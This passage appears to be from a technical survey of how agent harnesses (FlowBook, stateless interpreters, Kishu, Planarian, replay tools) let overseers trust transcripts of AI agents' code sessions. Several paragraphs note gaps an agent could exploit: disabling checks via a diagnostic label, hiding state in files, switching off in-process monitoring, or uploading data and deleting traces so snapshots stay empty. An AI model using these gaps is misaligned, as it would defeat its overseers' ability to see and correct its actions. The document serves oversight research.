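- $R_i \subseteq W_1 \cup \dots \cup W_{i-1}$: cells above it wrote everything it reads.
- $R_i \cap (W_{i+1} \cup \dots \cup W_n) = \emptyset$: no cell below it writes anything it reads.
- $W_i \cap (R_1 \cup \dots \cup R_{i-1}) = \emptyset$: it doesn't overwrite anything that a cell above it has read.

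The earlier calibration cell, `signal *= 1.8`, reads `signal` and then overwrites it, so FlowBook blocks it, restores the variables and reports the problem. It does so the first time the cell runs, before any repeated run could do damage. The user can fix the cell by giving the result a new name:

```python
signal = np.array([12.0])
calibrated = signal * 1.8
plot(calibrated)             # draws 21.6
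```

If the user changes the factor to 1.85 and reruns the second cell, `calibrated` becomes 12 × 1.85 = 22.2, however many times the cell runs.

The plot still shows 21.6 at that point, so FlowBook marks it as stale, meaning that its output may no longer be valid. An edited cell is stale until the user runs it. Running a cell can make later ones stale too. Let $W_i^{\text{old}}$ be the write set from cell $i$'s previous run, and $W_i^{\text{new}}$ the one from its latest run. FlowBook marks a cell $j$ further down if it reads or writes any location in either set:

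$$(R_j \cup W_j) \cap (W_i^{\text{old}} \cup W_i^{\text{new}}) \neq \emptyset.$$

FlowBook needs the old write set because an edit can remove an assignment. Suppose the first cell sets `z = 1`, the second sets `z = 5`, and the third prints `z`. The user deletes the assignment from the second cell and reruns it. The kernel still holds 5, but a fresh run would print 1. FlowBook marks the third cell as stale. It also marks the first cell, because that is now the nearest cell above the edited one that sets `z`. Rerunning both gives the correct result.

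### What the proof covers

Freund and colleagues proved that a notebook with no stale cells is output consistent, and checked the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. They also proved that a user who keeps running the topmost stale cell will eventually either bring every cell up to date or reach a cell that breaks a rule or raises an error and needs fixing. This second result assumes that a cell always writes the same values when given the same inputs.

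Output consistency doesn't constrain the variables left in the kernel, but one step of the proof shows that every location the current cells write has the value it would have at the end of the matching top-to-bottom run. An up-to-date cell can't depend on any variables that deleted cells left in memory, because some cell above it must have written whatever it reads.

The theorems are about a mathematical model of a notebook, and they apply to the software only if its read and write sets are complete. To be safe, FlowBook treats a read of a variable as a read of everything reachable from it. If FlowBook can't copy an object, such as an open file, it stops later cells from reading that object. The one deliberate gap is that users can turn off the checks for a cell by labeling it as diagnostic. A harness that relied on FlowBook would have to stop the agent from using this label.

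### How much working code breaks the rules

To find out how much existing code would have to change, Freund and colleagues ran their 61 Kaggle notebooks from top to bottom with blocking switched off. FlowBook flagged 203 of the 999 cells. The notebooks were still output consistent, since nobody had rerun anything yet. The researchers then reran each flagged cell and everything below it. If the flagged cell had overwritten something that an earlier cell read, they also tried rerunning the earlier cell.

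| Result of the reruns | Flagged cells | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A visible output or a written file changed | 126 | 62% |
| Variables changed, but no visible output did | 43 | 21% |
| The cell wrote the same values again | 23 | 11% |
| FlowBook had flagged the cell by mistake | 11 | 5% |

The 5% understates how often a user would have to rewrite safe code. The 23 cells that wrote the same values again include lines such as `df = df.dropna()`, which removes rows with missing entries and so changes nothing when run again. Counting both these cells and the mistaken flags, about one flagged cell in six posed no danger.

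Rewriting the cells was easy for an agent. One built on Claude Code repaired all 203, taking a median of 14 seconds per attempt to diagnose the problem and edit the code. A second agent reviewed the repairs, and the researchers compared the new outputs with the old ones. After these checks, seven of the 48 affected notebooks went back for another round of repairs, six of them because an output had changed.

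FlowBook added a median of 26 milliseconds per cell, and less than half a second for 98% of cells. The delay depends mainly on how much data FlowBook has to copy and compare, not on how long the cell runs. Of the 48 reruns that it slowed by more than a second, 25 came from one notebook with a 4.3-gigabyte table of numbers.

Nobody in this study used FlowBook to constrain an agent during its own analysis, but its rules would make a transcript much easier to follow. If a harness treated every action as a new cell at the bottom of a notebook, no later action could change a variable once any action had read it, so a reader who found the line that set the variable would know its value for the rest of the session.

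In the example where an agent accidentally removed 200 readings instead of 100, FlowBook would have rejected `df = df.iloc[100:]` and made the agent store the shorter table under a new name. FlowBook would also have rejected the agent's earlier `dropna` line, which caused no trouble. It is unknown how often such rejections would slow agents down or confuse them.

### Running cells in page order

Tidynote and Plainbook accept code that overwrites its own inputs, and make it safe by controlling where each run starts. When a user runs a cell, Tidynote clears all variables, runs the code of every previously executed cell above, and then runs the chosen cell. The original calibration code would work in Tidynote, because each run would start by loading the reading of 12 again. Tidynote greys out later outputs that need a rerun, and has a side panel where users can experiment without affecting the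 main notebook. Users can still skip a cell, so the visible code above a result isn't always the code that produced it.

This method repeats the earlier cells' calculations and side effects. Running 20 cells one at a time takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 cell runs. *Tidynote* describes a partial workaround that removes common printing and plotting commands from the repeated code, but other side effects would still recur. If the top cell sent an email, working through the 20 cells would send it 20 times.

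Plainbook avoids most of the repetition by saving the variables after every cell. Each cell always starts from the variables the previous one left, and if the user reruns an unchanged cell, Plainbook returns the saved result. A language model writes the code, so many users couldn't spot a problem in it. According to *Plainbook*, the saved copies can't track anything outside the Python variables, such as an open file.

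### Discarding the variables after every action

With a stateless interpreter, a reader knows that no variables exist at the start of every action. Any value the agent prints for later use also appears in the transcript. May and colleagues measured how using a stateless interpreter affects an agent's performance.

In the main task, the agent chooses items from a set of 40 to 65 whose weights, values and classes are hidden. It can inspect items with a tool, but it has to stay under a weight limit and may take items from only four classes, which it has to discover by trial and error. The score is the total value of the chosen items divided by the best possible total.

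The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on worked examples of the same 1,000 problems. One copy's examples used a persistent interpreter, and the other's used a stateless one. They then ran both copies in both interpreters on 25 new problems and limited how many tool calls one block of code could make.

| Trained with | Run with | Score, limit of 80 calls | Score, limit of 25 calls | Tokens per run, limit of 80 | Tokens per run, limit of 25 |
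|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Persistent | 0.77 | 0.66 | 37,000 | 113,000 |
| Persistent | Stateless | 0.61 | 0.07 | 162,000 | 498,000 |
| Stateless | Stateless | 0.51 | 0.26 | 146,000 | 172,000 |
| Stateless | Persistent | 0.23 | 0.12 | 128,000 | 288,000 |

With the higher limit, the agent trained with persistence could usually inspect all the items in one loop. When it lost its records, it rebuilt them in a single action, so it still scored 0.61 without persistence. But it used 4.4 times as many tokens, and in almost four turns per run it tried to use a variable that no longer existed.

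With the lower limit, the harness cut the loop off partway, the reset erased the partial records, and the agent started again from the beginning of the list. On average it made 681 inspections per run but saw only about 26 different items. It ran out of turns in 23 of the 25 runs.

Preserving the variables didn't correct the habits the agent had learned. In a follow-up, the harness preserved the variables whenever it cut an action off, without telling the agent. This recovered only about 17% of the lost quality. Telling the agent which variables had survived made it restart less often but didn't improve its score.

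The drop from 0.66 to 0.07 therefore comes from training an agent for one interpreter and running it in another, under a tight limit. It is weak evidence about how well an agent trained to work without persistence would do. When each agent uses the interpreter it was trained with, the persistent agent still scores higher, 0.77 to 0.51 with the higher limit and 0.66 to 0.26 with the lower one. But the training examples differed too. The stateless ones were about 2.3 times as long, and the researchers had to shorten at least 117 of the 1,000 to fit. With the higher limit, the agent trained for stateless use scored lower in a stateless interpreter than the agent trained with persistence did. With only 25 problems, that gap could be chance, but it suggests that the stateless training may have worked less well.

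Losing persistence also did more harm under a tight limit for retrained versions of two other small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In two other tasks, however, the agents made fewer tool calls in each block, so the lower limit rarely or never interrupted them. The researchers found no similar collapse in those tasks.

### What persistence is worth to larger models

Larger models that weren't fine-tuned for either interpreter seem to lose much less performance without persistence. Mao and colleagues gave ten models 240 simulated tasks, such as scheduling meetings and comparing grocery deliveries. The models wrote code for a stateless interpreter in one condition and for I-PTC, which keeps variables between actions, in the other. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

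| Model | Stateless | I-PTC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 37.3 | 46.4 | +9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 59.1 | 68.0 | +8.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 80.0 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.6 | 60.0 | +3.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75.5 | 78.9 | +3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71.3 | 72.8 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.8 | 82.9 | +0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.2 | 82.9 | −1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.9 | 80.6 | −3.3 |
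| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 75.3 | 71.8 | −3.5 |

Persistence accounts for only part of these differences, because I-PTC has two other features. It lets the model look up a tool's description only when needed, and it adds notes to those descriptions after errors in other tasks. With both features in a stateless interpreter, GPT-5.4 Mini's score rose from 59.1% to 64.7%. Adding persistence raised it another 3.3 points, just over a third of the total gain.

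The researchers made eight such comparisons, four with GPT-5.4 Mini and four with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Persistence raised the average score in all of them, by 0.6 to 5.7 points, but several of the gains were no bigger than the variation between runs. The result for Qwen understates the benefit of persistence, because with persistence but neither of the other features, Qwen scored 77.8%, which is better than in the stateless interpreter. The Claude models were not tested this way, so their lower scores may also come from the other features.

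The token savings came from looking up tool descriptions on demand, not from persistence, which on its own raised GPT-5.4 Mini's use from 72,000 to 129,000 tokens per task. Persistence did reduce repeated tool calls. When a user asked a follow-up question, the three models tested made 4 to 8 calls with I-PTC, compared with 27 to 31 without persistence.

An overseer who chose a stateless interpreter would probably see performance on tasks like these drop by a few percentage points and the agent repeat more calls. The repeated calls matter if they do more than read data. However, the tasks were short, and by late 2026 newer models had replaced several of those tested.

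Even with a stateless interpreter, an agent can keep hidden state on disk. For example, it can save a table to a file at the end of one action and load it at the start of the next. The transcript would then contain the commands to save and load the table, but not the table itself.

### What an overseer can rely on

The table sets out what each design offers a reader if it works as intended, and who has tried it.

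| Design | What a reader can assume | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| marimo | Outputs match the current code, unless a cell changes another cell's data in place or depends on files or random numbers | Automated edits to notebooks |
| FlowBook | If no cell is stale, the outputs and the variables that the cells write match some fresh run | Automated reruns; an agent repaired the flagged cells |
| Tidynote | A result comes from the cells above it, apart from any that the user skipped | 13 people |
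| Plainbook | Each cell started from the variables that the cell above it left | The developers' own data analysis, with code written by a language model |
| Stateless interpreter | No variable carries over from an earlier action | Agents carrying out whole tasks |

FlowBook offers the strongest guarantee for a notebook that an agent hands over, but only the stateless interpreter has been properly tested with agents. In those tests, both research teams scored the agents' results but didn't measure whether people reading the transcripts made fewer mistakes about the interpreter's state.

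### Files, processes and outside services

FlowBook is the only one of these designs that deals with files. It records which files a cell opens, treats every file the notebook reads as though a cell at the top had written it, and can restore files when it blocks a run. It can't restore anything on someone else's computer. FlowBook also checks a cell only after running it, so if a cell sends an email and then breaks a rule, the email has already gone out. FlowBook would restore the variables, the agent would correct the code and run it again, and the recipient would get a second copy.

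Automatic reruns carry a similar risk. If a cell in marimo charges customers according to a price list, editing the cell that loads the list will charge them again. A stateless interpreter doesn't rerun anything by itself, but an agent may repeat a call to recover a result it has lost.

None of the designs controls background work. FlowBook's proof assumes that variables change only when a cell runs. In the earlier example, a thread changed the price of a bolt five seconds after its action had finished, and FlowBook could not attribute that change to any run. Clearing the variables would also not affect a separate process, such as a script that keeps writing to a database.

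## Saving the state alongside the log

A harness can also let an agent change the state freely while saving copies of it. With a snapshot from the end of each step, an overseer can look up what a variable held at step 12, or compare the files at steps 12 and 13, without having to work it out from the code. Snapshots can also reveal changes that never entered the transcript, such as when the agent fetched a list of prices from a website and didn't print it.

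### Copying everything after each step

The simplest method is to copy the whole environment after every step. Saving a 200-step session with 2 GB in memory this way would need 400 GB of storage. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites E2B, a company that hosts isolated environments for agents, as taking about four seconds to save each gigabyte. At that speed, the copying would take about 27 minutes in total.

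In *Kishu*, Li, Chockchowwat and colleagues (2024) copied the memory of the whole process after each cell of a notebook with 49 cells and 31 MB of data. The copies took up 94 GB, or almost 2 GB each, because a process's memory holds much more than the data it has loaded.

Most of each copy is the same as the one before. Dong and colleagues found that when agents repaired software, an average step changed 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the files. At that rate, saving only the changes in the 200-step session would take one full copy of 2 GB and 199 partial copies of 0.244 GB, or about 51 GB in total, but it is difficult to find out what changed.

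### How Kishu finds what a cell changed

Kishu is an add-on for Jupyter that saves the variables after every cell and lets the user go back to any earlier state. It groups variables that lead to a shared object and saves each group together. Li and colleagues call such a group a co-variable. In the earlier example, `raw` and `clean` were two names for one list, so `clean.remove(9)` in the third cell also changed `raw`. If Kishu saved the two variables separately, loading them would create two lists, and a change to one would no longer affect the other. Most groups contain a single variable. One of the test notebooks had 172 variables in 170 groups.

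After each cell, Kishu goes through four steps:

1. It lists the names that the cell used. To do this, it modifies the interpreter's namespace so that it notes every time code reads, assigns or deletes a variable. The third cell used only `clean`.
2. It picks out the groups that contain those names, in this case the group of `raw` and `clean`. It can skip all the others, because no name outside a group leads to an object inside it.
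3. It maps every object that the names in the group lead to, with its type, memory address and contents, and compares this with the map from before the cell ran. The maps also show whether groups have merged or split.
4. It saves the groups that changed, along with the cell's code and a note of which saved versions the cell used.

To restore an earlier state, Kishu loads only the groups that differ between that state and the current one. Undoing the third cell would restore the three-item list without reloading a 2 GB table elsewhere in memory. If Kishu couldn't save a group, it loads the inputs of the cell that produced the group and reruns that cell.

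The list of changed groups is useful to an overseer even if nobody restores a saved state. Kishu would record that the third cell changed `raw`, although the cell's code doesn't mention that name.

### Kishu's cost and accuracy

Li and colleagues tested Kishu on eight notebooks. Its saved files were up to 4.55 times smaller than those of the next best existing tool. Saving took at most 15.5% of a notebook's running time, which was about two seconds over 81 cells in a notebook that ran for 13 seconds. Undoing a cell took less than a second in every test. Kishu took 0.4 seconds to undo a cell that had dropped a column from a 1.4 MB table. The tools that had to reload everything, including an unchanged 133 MB table, took at least six seconds.

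Kishu was also tested on whether it noticed changes to 146 types of object from popular data-science packages. It never missed a change. For 14 types it reported a change when there wasn't one, which wastes some storage and would add false alarms to a report. Another 12 types had faults in the code that saves them, so an object can load without an error and still have the wrong contents. Kishu lets users list types that it should recompute instead, but an overseer who treats saved values as evidence would have to know which types to list.

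Kishu works less well when one group holds most of the data. When Li and colleagues put ten 64 MB arrays in a list and changed one, Kishu saved all ten. Most variables in their notebooks were in small groups, but a neural network and the optimiser that trains it share the network's weights, so they would form one large group.

*LooseLeaf* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves each variable separately but replaces shared objects with references, so an optimiser's file points to the weights saved with the network. It stores bulk data apart from these small files and, for data on a graphics processor, copies only the 2 MB regions that changed. However, it was built to move a notebook between machines, and it updates the bulk data in place, overwriting earlier values. Each variable has a version number, but an overseer who wanted the weights from, say, step 12 would need a modified system that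 also kept the old regions.

### Saved states with code written by an agent

Fang, Chockchowwat and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale Evaluation of Notebook Checkpointing with AI Agents*, tested Kishu on code that GPT-4o wrote to build prediction models from a small table of *Titanic* passengers. The researchers repeatedly picked a random earlier cell and asked GPT-4o to continue differently from there, which produced 1,000 alternative paths and 2,848 cells. Each time, they also cut the conversation back to that cell, so GPT-4o's context contained nothing about the paths it had already tried.

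They then ran the code in the same kernel without restoring anything and found 355 cases in which code used a variable that another path had changed. In one, a path had drawn a new `X_test`, the data for testing a model. A later path tested its own model on this `X_test`, which overlapped with the model's training data, so the accuracy was misleading. Restoring the saved state at the start of each path prevented these errors.

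The 355 cases don't tell us how often the problem occurs with ordinary agents, which don't jump to random earlier cells a hundred times in one session. They do show that when a harness rewinds a conversation without rewinding the interpreter, the resulting transcript can make sense but describe a session that never took place.

Saving the state required a modest amount of storage. Exploring three paths with a 450 MB dataset produced 358 MB of saved data and took 169 seconds, compared with 141 seconds without saving. With larger datasets, saving sometimes failed because an object exceeded the storage software's size limit. Fang and colleagues think they could fix this by splitting large objects.

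### Planarian's statepoints

Kishu saves only an interpreter's variables. Planarian, the system that Guo and colleagues built for agents, also covers files, running processes and some outside services. Its snapshots, called statepoints, have four parts:

- a process checkpoint, which is a copy of the memory of everything running in the agent's isolated environment, or sandbox
- a snapshot of the sandbox's file system
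- a position in the numbered list of calls that the agent has made to outside services
- a description of the state, to which Planarian later adds what happened when the agent continued from there

To take a statepoint, Planarian blocks new commands and calls and waits for current ones to finish. It then freezes the sandbox, saves the first three parts, and unfreezes the sandbox. If any part fails, Planarian doesn't treat the statepoint as valid.

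Process checkpoints after the first usually save only the memory that has changed. The file system never overwrites old data in place, so Planarian can take a snapshot without copying any data, as long as the old version is kept available.

Planarian can't copy a company's database in this way, so it records how to undo each change. Suppose the agent sends this command to a database of orders:

```sql
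DELETE FROM orders WHERE total < 10;
```

Planarian passes the command through a proxy, which first saves the rows the command will delete. For commands that add rows, the proxy records which rows are new. To return to an earlier statepoint, Planarian undoes the later commands in reverse order, then restores the files and the processes. Guo and colleagues designed these records for undoing mistakes, but the saved rows would also help an overseer see which orders the agent deleted, since the transcript shows only the rule for deleting them.

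The proxy rejects any request it can't undo, so an agent couldn't use it to send an email. The current version supports only database commands. It also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If the agent raised a price from 0.10 to 0.12 and a colleague then set it to 0.15, undoing the agent's change would reset the price to 0.10 and erase the colleague's change.

Guo and colleagues measured the slowdown by replaying recorded agent sessions with and without statepoints after each call. Planarian added 1% to the time for nine system-administration tasks, while full snapshots added 20%. For 16 software-configuration tasks, Planarian added less than 3% and full snapshots added 59%. For 50 database tasks, which also used the proxy, Planarian added 3%.

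These figures are low partly because Planarian does most of the saving while the agent waits for the model to reply. A faster model would leave less time to save during that wait. The figures cover only time, and an overseer who kept every statepoint would also need to plan for storage.

### What each kind of snapshot captures

| Method | Captures | Misses | How a person reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
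| Process checkpoint | Memory, threads and open connections to files | File contents, outside services and often graphics-processor memory | By restoring a copy of the process and inspecting it |
| File-system snapshot | Files, including installed packages | Variables, running processes and outside services | By opening or comparing files |
| Variable-level saving | Named variables and the links between them | Files, other processes, outside services and objects that can't be saved | By loading and comparing variables |
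| Undo records for a service | Data that the agent's calls changed | Changes by other people or by routes around the proxy | By reading the saved rows |

Process checkpoints capture the most about a running program, but they are the hardest to read. Finding the length of a table in a raw copy of memory is impractical, so the overseer has to restore the process in isolation. In Li and colleagues' tests, the standard Linux tool for process checkpoints also failed on data in a graphics processor and on work spread across several processes. Variable-level saving handled both, but it works only with interpreters it has been adapted for.

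An overseer who combines methods has to make sure the saved parts come from the same moment. If a harness copies the files after step 12 and the memory after step 13, the copies may show a table with 950 rows on disk and 850 in memory, even though the files and memory matched after each step. Dong and colleagues avoid this in DeltaBox by saving both while the agent is idle between actions. Each save takes about 11 milliseconds.

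DeltaBox is meant for agents that try many approaches and go back when one fails. To save space, it can delete snapshots from abandoned approaches once the search can no longer return to them. An investigator might most want to see those snapshots, since the agent may have done something harmful before it went back. The log also needs protection from rollback, because if a harness kept it inside the sandbox, restoring the files would delete the latest entries. In *Agent libOS* (2026), restoring an earlier state leaves the records of past actions and their outside effects in place.

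### A short report for each step

Few overseers would want to look through 200 copies of an interpreter's memory. A program could compare each snapshot with the previous one and add a few lines to the transcript. For the third cell in the example with `raw` and `clean`, in a session that also updated a file, the report might look like this:

```text
variables added:     none
variables changed:   raw, clean (one shared list): 3 entries -> 2
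variables deleted:   none
files changed:       prices.csv (hash 9f2c... -> 41ab...)
```

For the 1,000-row session, the report after action 3 would show `df` shrinking from 950 rows to 850, even though the action ended in an error. The report after action 4 would show it shrinking again, to 750.

If an agent multiplies a column by 1.8 twice, the table's row count stays the same, so the report should also include a hash of the contents. A hash shows that something changed but not how, so for tables of numbers it would help to add each column's average and number of missing values.

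Reports like these take up little space. If a harness wrote 100 bytes about each of 50 variables after each of 200 steps, the total would be 1 MB. A harness could therefore keep a report for every step and full snapshots for only a few. The overseer would then know when `df` lost its rows but might not be able to recover them.

Fang, Chockchowwat and colleagues tested a similar idea with 20 students in *Enhancing Computational Notebooks with Code+Data Space Versioning* (2025). Half the students used Kishuboard, an interface to Kishu that shows the variables at each saved step and lets users search for every step that changed a given variable. One task was to find the code that had corrupted a variable. Seven of the ten Kishuboard users rated the search "very useful" for the notebook with that task.

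Across all five tasks, the students with Kishuboard were 62% faster when the notebook's code was slow to run. When the code ran quickly, they were about 26% faster, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.079). Much of the gain came from not having to rerun cells, which matters less to someone who only wants to know what happened. The students were also investigating notebooks they had just run themselves, not an agent's session of several hundred steps.

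### Objects and services that can't be copied

Some objects, such as a live connection to a group of computers, exist only as part of a running program. NBRewind, the system Azaz, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) present in *Efficiently Reproducing Distributed Workflows in Notebook-based Systems*, saves the code that opened the connection and runs it again when someone needs the object.

Recomputing objects works well for restoring a notebook, but a recomputed object is weaker evidence than a saved one. If the original code used random numbers without a fixed seed, Kishu can't reproduce the same object. A report should therefore label each value as saved, recomputed or unavailable.

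Outside services are a larger gap. DeltaBox doesn't undo changes on remote computers, and Planarian needs a proxy written for each kind of service. For a service without a proxy, the overseer has to either rely on the provider's records or have the harness query the service after each step and save the response.

### Secrets, personal data and tampering

A snapshot can contain passwords, access keys and customer records that the agent never printed. A transcript might show only that the agent loaded a customer table, while the snapshot contains every name in it. If the company later deletes a customer's details from the live table, earlier snapshots will still contain them. Organisations that keep snapshots need to encrypt them, limit who can open them and set a date for deleting them.

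Difference reports expose much less, but someone can still recover some values from their hashes. If a variable holds a four-digit code, anyone with its hash can hash all 10,000 possibilities until one matches.

Kishu also runs partly inside the interpreter it monitors, so code written by the agent could in principle switch off the monitoring or change how an object is saved. Loading saved Python objects is also risky because the standard format, pickle, can run code as it loads. An overseer should open such files only in an isolated environment. A snapshot the harness takes from outside the sandbox is harder for the agent to tamper with.

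### Changes between two snapshots

Snapshots record the state only when the harness takes them. If a background thread changes a price while the agent waits for the model's next reply, a report that compares the ends of steps 12 and 13 will make it look as if step 13 changed the price. Taking a second snapshot just before each action would separate changes made during the wait from changes made during the action, but it would double the number of saves.

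More frequent snapshots don't help when a single action makes a change and then reverses it. An agent could run a script that copies a customer table to a temporary file, uploads the file to another server and then deletes the temporary file. The variables and files would be the same before and after, so the report would be empty. The end-state record that Theodoro used to count actions missed some of them for the same reason. To catch the upload, the harness would have to record what the script did while it ran, for example by tracing its system calls.

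## What replaying a session can and cannot prove

Snapshots record how a step began and ended. To find out what happened in between, an overseer can replay the session, a feature many recording systems for agents offer. But "replay" can mean two things. Playback feeds the recorded model and tool responses back to the agent's program without carrying out the original actions. Re-execution runs the recorded code again and compares the results with the record. The difference matters because playback can succeed on a log that omits much of what the agent did.

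### How playback works

A replay system has to intercept the agent's requests, save the replies, and later match each new request to a saved reply. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a tool that places a proxy between the agent's program and the network. During recording, the proxy saves each request and its reply. During replay, it cuts off the network, computes a key from each new request and returns the recorded reply with the same key. agrepl also runs the agent's original program again, so local code, such as a line that sorts a list, executes a second time. Its documentation describes replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution", which is true only of the network traffic.

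*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) has the developer mark each function in which the agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. During replay, it matches calls to recorded replies by name and count, so the third call to a function gets that function's third recorded reply. An extra or missing call causes an error. If the program calls two functions in the wrong order but the right number of times, Chronicle doesn't detect the change. Any call the developer forgot to mark runs live.

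Most agent systems store their state separately from their log. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which instead computes the state from the log. Pieces of code called behaviours react to new events, call models or tools, and add further events. ActiveGraph matches recorded replies to model requests using a hash of the whole request, including the instructions and tool descriptions, so a recorded reply no longer matches if a developer changes even one word of the prompt.

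Each rule has a limitation. Matching requests by content alone can't distinguish two identical requests that got different replies, such as two price checks a minute apart. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes SymTrace, a system that checks both a request's position and its content, and stops at the first mismatch.

ActiveGraph users can choose what happens at a mismatch. In permissive mode, the default for loading a run, a request without a matching reply goes to the live model, and the answer becomes a new event. In strict mode, ActiveGraph reruns the behaviours, compares each event with the recorded one, and stops at the first difference. A behaviour that reads the computer's clock can pass in permissive mode and fail in strict mode. A successful strict replay, which Nakajima calls a proof that the run is reproducible, checks only what appears in the events,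 so a behaviour that deleted a file directly and then added the usual event would pass.

### Where the recording boundary lies

For an agent that writes code, whether a replay runs that code again depends on what was recorded. If the harness records "run this Python" as one tool call, the replay returns the saved output without starting the interpreter. If the harness records network traffic instead, the interpreter runs the code again and only the web replies come from the record.

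Programmers used that combination long before language-model agents. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes the rr debugger, which draws the boundary around a group of running programs. rr records what crosses the boundary, mainly the results of system calls, and exactly when the operating system interrupted the programs. It then repeats the computation with the same contents in memory, supplying the recorded results instead of opening files or contacting other computers.

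In principle, an overseer could record a Python interpreter this way and look up the length of `df` after any line, including lines that printed nothing. Recording and replay each took less than twice the normal running time on programs that do little work in parallel. But rr runs only one thread at a time and blocks direct use of graphics processors, which many data-analysis agents need. It can also miss data that an unrecorded program writes into shared memory. O'Callahan and colleagues also assume that the recorded program isn't trying to subvert the recording, which may not be true of an untrusted agent.

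### How well playback performs in tests

Mudasiru played back recordings of five workloads 250 times in total, and every playback reproduced its recording. The median step took 98.3% less time because the program no longer waited for the network. Nakajima's ActiveGraph example researches three companies and produces 671 events from 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. A second run gave the same log. Both runs used replies that came with the software, so they test ActiveGraph's bookkeeping but not its ability to capture a live session.

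Chawla and Koul tested six small agents whose tools did something unsafe. One sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the request was for about $1,000. Full playback reproduced every run in all 20 repetitions, but the tests used a fixed stand-in for the model, so there was little randomness to overcome.

Chawla and Koul then checked whether a recorded incident could serve as a test of repaired code. Each tool had a faulty version, a fixed version and a harmlessly reworded version of the fix. When the replay answered every call from the record, it returned the old unsafe result without running the tool, so the test failed all three versions. Their alternative, cut-point replay, plays back the events before the tool call and then runs the tool itself. It failed the faulty version and passed the other two in all six cases.

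They also made 192 small changes to the fixed tools. Cut-point replay detected 51 of them, and full playback detected none because it doesn't run the changed code. Of the 141 that cut-point replay missed, 110 had no effect on the recorded case, and 31 changed only details that the test deliberately ignored.

### Which claim each kind of replay supports

Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, a report from October on a recorder for agent runs, describes five replay modes, three of which run nothing.

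| Mode | What it does | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | Displays the record | The record is readable |
| Semantic | Scores the recorded responses by similarity of wording | The wording is similar, though the meaning may differ |
| Exact | Checks that the record fixes the software versions and has a seed for every model call | Someone could attempt an exact repeat |
| Mocked | Runs the original command with recorded model replies and some recorded tool results | The program makes the same calls when it gets the same replies |
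| Intervention | Runs the command with some model replies changed | The program would have acted this way after a different reply |

By default, a mocked replay fails if the program makes a call without a recorded reply or if it finishes with a recorded reply unused. A permissive option turns these failures into warnings and can send some model calls to the live provider. NovaFabric reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them.

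An earlier paper, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's *NovaFabric* (September 2026), tested mocked replay on ten scenarios. None made a live model call, but only two finished within five minutes. The tested version played back only the model's replies, so the other eight scenarios tried to reach real computers and waited for an answer. The current version can also return recorded results for some tools, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili has not yet repeated the test with it.

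A replay can be accurate about the wrong thing. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the experimenter fixes the tools' responses or the environment they read. A controlled replay needs a rule for handling calls that the original agent never made. The experimenter also has to choose whether to compare the final decision, the set of tools, their order, their arguments or their results.

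How consistent an agent looks across replays depends heavily on what the overseer compares. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, handled 50 invented data problems three times each. The three runs reached the same decision in 84% of cases, used the same set of tools in 56%, and called the tools in the same order in 26%. In one case, involving a negative trade price, the agent decided to quarantine the record every time but called the tool for alerting a human in only one of the three runs. An overseer who compared only decisions would have counted that case as a perfect repeat.

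More runs also make perfect agreement less likely. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that picks one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The probability that $k$ independent runs all agree is

$$0.9^k + 0.1^k,$$

which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight, although the agent hasn't changed.

### A log that agrees with itself

Suppose that an agent fetches a price list and works out the cost of an order:

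```python
prices = fetch_prices()         # action 1  reply: a bolt costs 0.10
order = 500 * prices["bolt"]    # action 2
```

Neither action prints anything. Between them, a colleague working in the same kernel changes the price to 0.12, and the harness doesn't record the change. In the live interpreter, `order` is therefore 60.

| Test | Result | Does it reveal the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Play back the interpreter's outputs | Both outputs are empty, as in the log | No |
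| Run the code with the recorded price and compare outputs | `order` is 50, but both outputs are still empty | No |
| Run the code with the recorded price and compare variables with a snapshot | `order` is 50, but 60 in the snapshot | Yes |

The first test would not reveal any unrecorded change, because it uses only the log. If two sessions left the same log but only one included the colleague's edit, playback would be identical for both, and an overseer couldn't tell from a successful playback which session took place.

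In a theorem about replaying agents' actions, *Proof of Execution* (2026) states that the replay reaches the original result only if no hidden input entered the computation. This condition is an assumption of the theorem, and a successful replay does not establish it. The paper describes a replay's fidelity as internal consistency under the recorded context.

A failed playback is more informative than a successful one. If the program requests a reply that isn't in the log, either the log is missing an entry or the program has changed. Playback can reveal a missing entry only if the program needs it.

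Seyedkazemi Ardebili's September tests include a real case of silent loss. An earlier build of NovaFabric appeared to capture runs successfully, but its records of network calls, file changes and human approvals were always empty because the part of the software that should have received these events was not connected. No error appeared. Playing back the model's replies wouldn't have revealed the loss, because the replies were intact. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found it by comparing the records with a list of the kinds of events that each scenario should have produced. The replay records also wrongly listed tool calls as answered from the record when NovaFabric had not answered any.

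Restored copies of a session can also agree with one another but differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tool calls fail at random. They restored each state five times and continued with a fixed program instead of a model. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when 5% of tool calls failed and in 20 when 20% failed.

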